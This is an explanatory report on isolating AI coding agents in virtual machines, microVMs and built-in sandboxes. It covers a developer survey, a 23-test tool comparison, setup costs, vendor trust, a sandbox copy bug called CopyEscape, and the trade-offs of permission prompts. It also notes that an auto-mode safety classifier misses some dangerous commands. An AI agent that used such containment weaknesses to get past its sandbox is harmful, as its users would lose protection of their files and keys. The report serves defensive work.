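A useful test would compare four setups: running directly on the host, in a virtual machine with a broad token and open network, in one with a limited token, and in one with a limited token, egress control and a credential proxy. Testers would place decoy files and keys on the host, in the guest and in a set of GitHub repositories, then run the same malicious packages and hostile agents in each setup. They would record which decoys got out and which keys still worked after they deleted the machine. They would also need to give each setup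 ordinary programming tasks, since people turn off controls that break their work.

If most of the valuable decoys leaked from the second setup, a user with little time should start by restricting the token and the network, which doesn't require a virtual machine. If the second setup kept most of them safe, a plain virtual machine would be a good first step even for someone who never configures a proxy.

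## What a virtual machine costs, and how many people use one

A virtual machine protects developers only while they use it, and most who run coding agents probably don't use one. The best figures come from a small survey, whose respondents complained more about setup work than slowness.

### The SideKernel survey

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis ran an online survey to find out what puts developers off sandboxes. Of the 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Among those agent users, 26 (38.2%) were using some kind of isolation for their agents, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used any.

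The 38% figure covers more than virtual machines. The 26 current users could name more than one tool. Twelve used Docker Sandboxes, Docker's microVM product, and nine ran a full virtual machine. Seven used nono, which applies rules through the host's own kernel, and two kept a separate computer for AI. So only about 13% of the agent users ran a full virtual machine. Including microVMs, the share was between 18% and about 31%, depending on how many people used both.

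The figure also leaves out some people who rely on the sandbox built into their agent. Seven of the 35 people who had "never" used isolation said that sandbox was sufficient.

The survey asked the 33 current and former users what had caused them trouble:

- Eight had to set everything up again, including their tools, settings and logins.
- Eight had difficulty with networking, such as reaching a web server in the sandbox from the host.
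- Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host.
- Five found the installation too hard, and five found it confusing to manage several sandboxes.
- Four said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their computer.

Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. But six of the seven respondents who had tried isolation and given it up said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort, though seven people are too few to prove much.

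Of the 35 who had never used isolation, 21 had never considered it and 11 didn't know of a good option. Nine said the benefit didn't seem worth the effort, and four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Low use is weak evidence that virtual machines are too burdensome, because most of the non-users had never considered isolation.

These percentages can't be applied to developers in general. Prasakis recruited people through his own professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech's forums and Slack channels. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. He thinks real adoption is probably much lower than 38%, and he treats the answers as informal signals. He also wrote the list of possible difficulties, which may have steered people toward the ones he had in mind.

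### Twenty-three tests of five tools

Prasakis grouped the most common complaints into three categories and wrote 23 tests to see which microVM tools for Macs dealt with them. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes tied for first.

| Tool | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Setup (9 tests) | Total (23 tests) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
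| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

A tool passes a test if it has a documented feature that does what the test requires, however awkward that feature is to use. One test starts a web server in the sandbox and checks whether the user can open it to the host without restarting the sandbox. SideKernel opens the port automatically and Docker Sandboxes needs a command, but both pass. The other three tools fail because the user has to choose the port before the sandbox starts. Every test has the same weight, so pasting a screenshot into Claude counts as much as keeping installed packages after a restart.

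The scores measure what a tool can do, not how easy it is to use. Prasakis built SideKernel, chose and scored the tests, and used the results to improve his tool. He tried to limit bias by fixing the pass criteria in advance and describing awkward features in separate notes.

At least one of his decisions favored the competition. His test for copying in an outside file required that the user could do it without running a command on the host, yet he passed Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and SmolVM, which all need one. Another result is out of date. Docker Sandboxes failed the test for pasting an image, but Docker now documents a setting that allows it. The setting is off by default because it lets programs in the sandbox read images from the host's clipboard. A difference of one or two points between the leaders means very little.

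Prasakis meant to include a sixth tool, VibeBox, but couldn't get it to work on either of two Macs, even though he followed its instructions.

### Setting one up by hand

Atomic Object's *How I Used Lima for an AI Coding Agent Sandbox* describes how a developer set up a virtual machine on a Mac with Lima, the free program that shares the user's whole home folder by default. The developer wrote a configuration file that removes this sharing and gives the machine 10 virtual processors and a 15 GiB disk, then connected only the project folder when creating the machine.

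At first, Lima installed the development tools while creating the machine. The installation gave no sign of progress and sometimes timed out, so the developer moved it into a script to run afterwards. To use the same machine for a second project, the user has to stop it and add another folder to its configuration.

The project's database stayed on the host, and the tests in the guest use settings in the configuration to connect to it. This avoided moving the database but weakened the isolation. The sample settings log in as `sa`, the administrator account of Microsoft's SQL Server, so an agent that used them could change or delete any database on that server.

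The developer still highly recommends the setup because the agents can work without interruption. But each of these steps matches a complaint in the survey, and someone who had never used a virtual machine could easily spend a day on them.

The alternatives to a virtual machine can also be laborious. Kaiser (2026), in *Podman, MicroVMs Or The Cloud*, wanted agents in a container to start Supabase, a set of database and login services that runs in Docker. The official add-on for running Docker inside a development container takes one line to enable, but it gives the container enough privileges to take over the host. A proxy that blocks dangerous Docker commands reduced that risk, but it also stopped the agent from starting Supabase. Sysbox, which replaces part of Docker, removes the need for those privileges. However, it runs only on Linux, and the user has to install a package and two background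 services and restart Docker. For a project like this, a virtual machine with its own copy of Docker may be simpler.

### Memory, disk and speed

Most published memory figures are the amount a user allocated to a virtual machine, not how much more memory it uses than the same work would need on the host. Stapelberg gives each of his microVMs 4 GB, so running three at once could take 12 GB. That hardly matters on a workstation, but it is most of the memory in a 16 GB laptop that also has to run a browser and an editor.

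Disk use depends on how much the machines share. According to Docker's *Architecture*, each of its sandboxes keeps its own packages and Docker images, so two sandboxes that need the same database image each store a copy. Sandboxes stay on the disk until the user deletes them, so a person who creates one for every project and forgets about them could lose a lot of space, like the people who found Cowork's 10 GB of files.

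Starting a virtual machine now adds little time to an hour-long coding session. Pillar Security's *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code* gives start-up times of about 150 milliseconds for the Firecracker microVMs of E2B, a cloud service, and about 90 milliseconds for the containers of Daytona, a competitor. These numbers come from data centers, so they don't predict the delay on a laptop. Docker says its local sandboxes start in seconds once the first run has downloaded the agent's image.

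Shared folders slow down file access, because each time the guest reads a project file stored on the host, the request has to pass between the two systems. A build that opens thousands of small files makes thousands of these requests. Docker Sandboxes caches recently read files to reduce the delay. Docker also advises against sharing a network drive, because every read and write would then cross the network. It gives no measurements of how much slower a typical build becomes. Keeping the project on the guest's own disk avoids the delay, but the user then has to copy the work back to the host.

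All five tools in Prasakis's comparison failed to notify programs in the guest when the user edited a shared file on the Mac. Many development servers wait for such a notice before they rebuild a page. A developer who edits on the Mac while the server runs in the guest may therefore have to restart the server by hand or set it to check the files at intervals.

### Work that doesn't fit in a Linux guest

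Developers of Mac apps have the clearest reason not to use these tools. SideKernel and its rivals run Linux, so the agent can't test an app written with SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building interfaces, and some macOS commands are missing. A sandbox based on Seatbelt avoids this problem because the agent runs directly in macOS. A full macOS virtual machine is another option, but Prasakis calls this heavy. Docker Sandboxes also gives the agent a Linux system on every host, so people who write Windows programs have a similar problem.

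Graphics processors are still awkward to use in virtual machines. According to sk's *Introduction to Docker Sandboxes*, as of August 2026 the product could pass an Nvidia graphics processor to a sandbox only on Linux, and only as an experimental feature. Long's agents still send their graphics jobs to a container on the host.

In that version, Docker also required the host to be a Mac with Apple's own processor, a Windows 11 machine with an Intel or AMD processor, or an Ubuntu 24.04 machine with KVM. Someone whose work desktop is already a virtual machine needs nested virtualization, which lets one virtual machine run another, and may not be allowed to turn it on.

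### What Docker Sandboxes makes easier

Docker sells its product mainly as a remedy for these inconveniences. When it introduced the microVM version in January, it called full virtual machines "slow, manual, and hard to reuse across projects" (Docker, 2026). The user now installs `sbx`, signs in, goes to the project folder and types `sbx run claude`. Docker creates the microVM, connects the folder and starts Claude Code, which is already installed in the image. Each sandbox also has its own copy of Docker.

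Most microVM software comes from cloud computing and runs on Linux. Docker wrote its own version, which uses the hypervisor that comes with macOS, Windows or Linux, and said this made microVMs start quickly on all three. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) gives no start-up times and ends with the claim "There is no tradeoff". Docker's documentation, however, lists "higher resource overhead" as a drawback of the isolation.

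Docker Sandboxes still has some inconveniences. It doesn't bring over the user's personal Claude Code settings or hooks, though it can import skills. Docker says the `ping` command can't work from a sandbox, and a program that looks for a service at the host's usual local address won't find it there. If the Docker login expires while a script is using `sbx`, the user has to sign in again.

### Another vendor to trust

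Someone who uses Docker Sandboxes to keep Anthropic's program off the host has to install Docker's program there. Docker tells Ubuntu users to begin by downloading a script from its website and running it as root. Claude Code's install script needs only ordinary user permissions, so in this respect Docker asks for more trust than Anthropic does.

Prasakis describes Docker Sandboxes as free but closed-source, so users can't inspect the code that separates the agent from their files. They also need a Docker account, even to run a sandbox locally. Docker says this ties each sandbox to a real person, which matters to companies that keep audit logs but does little for someone working alone. By default, `sbx` reports which commands the user ran, whether each one succeeded, how long it took and the user's Docker name. It doesn't report prompts or code, and users can turn the reports off with `sbx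 settings set telemetry.disabled true` followed by `sbx daemon restart`.

Parts of the product run on the host, outside the microVM, including the network proxy and any local MCP servers that the user registers with Docker, even those packaged as containers. The product is also new, and researchers found a serious bug, nicknamed CopyEscape, in the command that copies files between a sandbox and the host. sk advises against using versions older than 0.38.0 to copy files out of a distrusted sandbox.

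Docker doesn't supply the model or the harness, so developers who use its sandbox split their trust between two companies. Many already run Docker's software, so the sandbox would add little new risk for them. Docker's data collection is also modest and clearly documented, unlike the browser files that Claude Desktop wrote.

People who want to inspect the code can use open-source tools instead. One, microsandbox, runs on macOS, Linux and Windows, but in Prasakis's tests the user had to install the agent and set up each shared folder. Another, devvm, uses Lima to create one virtual machine per project. It shares the project folder and the agent's skills with the machine, and a proxy on the host adds the user's token to requests and limits where those requests can go. This removes much of the manual work in the Atomic Object setup.

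### The case for not bothering

An ordinary developer can prevent many of the likely losses without a virtual machine. A built-in sandbox, when turned on, stops the agent from deleting the home folder. Backups and a copy of the project on GitHub make other deletions recoverable. Limiting the agent's token to one repository protects the other repositories, and the user can block the agent's commands from reading `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`. These precautions take perhaps an hour. A virtual machine would mainly add protection against malicious code that gets past the host's kernel or the harness's rules. The source code and the token would still be exposed inside the guest.

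Some evidence suggests that barriers lighter than a virtual machine help. In *AI Insight #5*, from September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting reports testing four sandboxes against six kinds of attack. The four were Claude Code's built-in sandbox, nono and two tools that TNG made itself. None blocked everything, but TNG concluded that each was better than no sandbox. TNG did not test a virtual machine, so the results can't show how much more one would have stopped.

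Choosing a tool also takes work. Kingscote calls sandboxing for AI "an exhaustive and exhausting ecosystem", and Prasakis listed 21 alternatives to his own product. In November, *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026) compared nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell for Kudelski Security. A developer who has to read comparisons like this before starting may reasonably turn on the built-in sandbox instead.

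People who dislike the built-in sandboxes don't always move to a virtual machine. *Custom coding agent sandboxing with nono*, on fingon.iki.fi, describes repeated trouble with the sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code, partly because the Go programming language's build files were in unusual folders. Its author settled on nono for all agents, which meant one set of rules to maintain and no second operating system.

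This is a good argument for someone who mostly fears accidents and will take the simpler precautions. It is weaker for people who, like Long, install many packages and keep a password manager on the same computer. It also depends on people changing several settings, because Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and both vendors' sandboxes let commands read most files.

### The time saved on permission prompts

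Many people who use a virtual machine say it is worth the effort because the agent no longer has to stop and ask for permission. The Atomic Object developer finds agents most effective when they can run without frequent intervention. Stacklok's *Your AI agent doesn’t deserve root access*, which promotes the company's own microVM tool, makes the same point about an agent that asks "may I?" every thirty seconds. Docker turns off permission prompts by default in its sandboxes because it considers the sandbox the safety boundary.

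How much time a virtual machine saves depends on how many permission prompts the user would otherwise answer. Suppose it takes three hours to set up and spares the user 50 prompts a day at ten seconds each. It saves about eight minutes a day, so the user recovers the setup time in about 22 working days. Anthropic found that Claude Code's built-in sandbox removed 84% of prompts in its own use. If the user already has the sandbox on and gets the same reduction, only eight prompts a day are left, and recovering the three hours takes about 135 working days.

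Those totals include only the time users spend answering prompts. An agent that asks for approval just after its user leaves for lunch may do nothing for an hour. But auto mode also prevents most of these delays, and it doesn't need a virtual machine. Saving time is therefore a strong reason to choose a virtual machine over manual approval, but a weak reason to choose one over auto mode. A virtual machine still has the advantage of removing the prompts without relying on auto mode's classifier, which misses about one dangerous command in ten.

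By shortening setup, a tool like Docker Sandboxes changes the break-even point more than any time saved on prompts could. If setup takes 20 minutes instead of three hours, a user who gets eight prompts a day recovers the setup time in 15 working days.

### A trial that would settle it

Nobody has published a comparison of how much work ordinary developers get done under each arrangement. A useful trial would randomly assign several hundred of them to auto mode on the host, a built-in sandbox, Docker Sandboxes or a virtual machine they set up themselves. The researchers would record setup time, hours lost to broken tools, and the number of interruptions and finished tasks. They would also run the same builds on identical laptops to measure memory use, disk use and the delay from shared folders.

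The most important result would be how many people in each group were still using their barrier after three months, and whether those who had stopped blamed speed, setup or something else. If most of the Docker group were still using theirs and had finished as much work as the others, the extra time and effort would no longer be a good reason for most developers to avoid a microVM. If most of them had gone back to running agents directly on the host, a weaker barrier that people leave on would probably protect more developers.

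A larger survey could show how common each arrangement is if it sampled developers in general and asked separately about full virtual machines, microVMs, containers and built-in sandboxes. Neither study would show how often a virtual machine prevents a serious loss, because that requires counts of infections and accidents on developers' computers. Without those counts, a careful user can estimate the cost of a virtual machine much better than its benefit.
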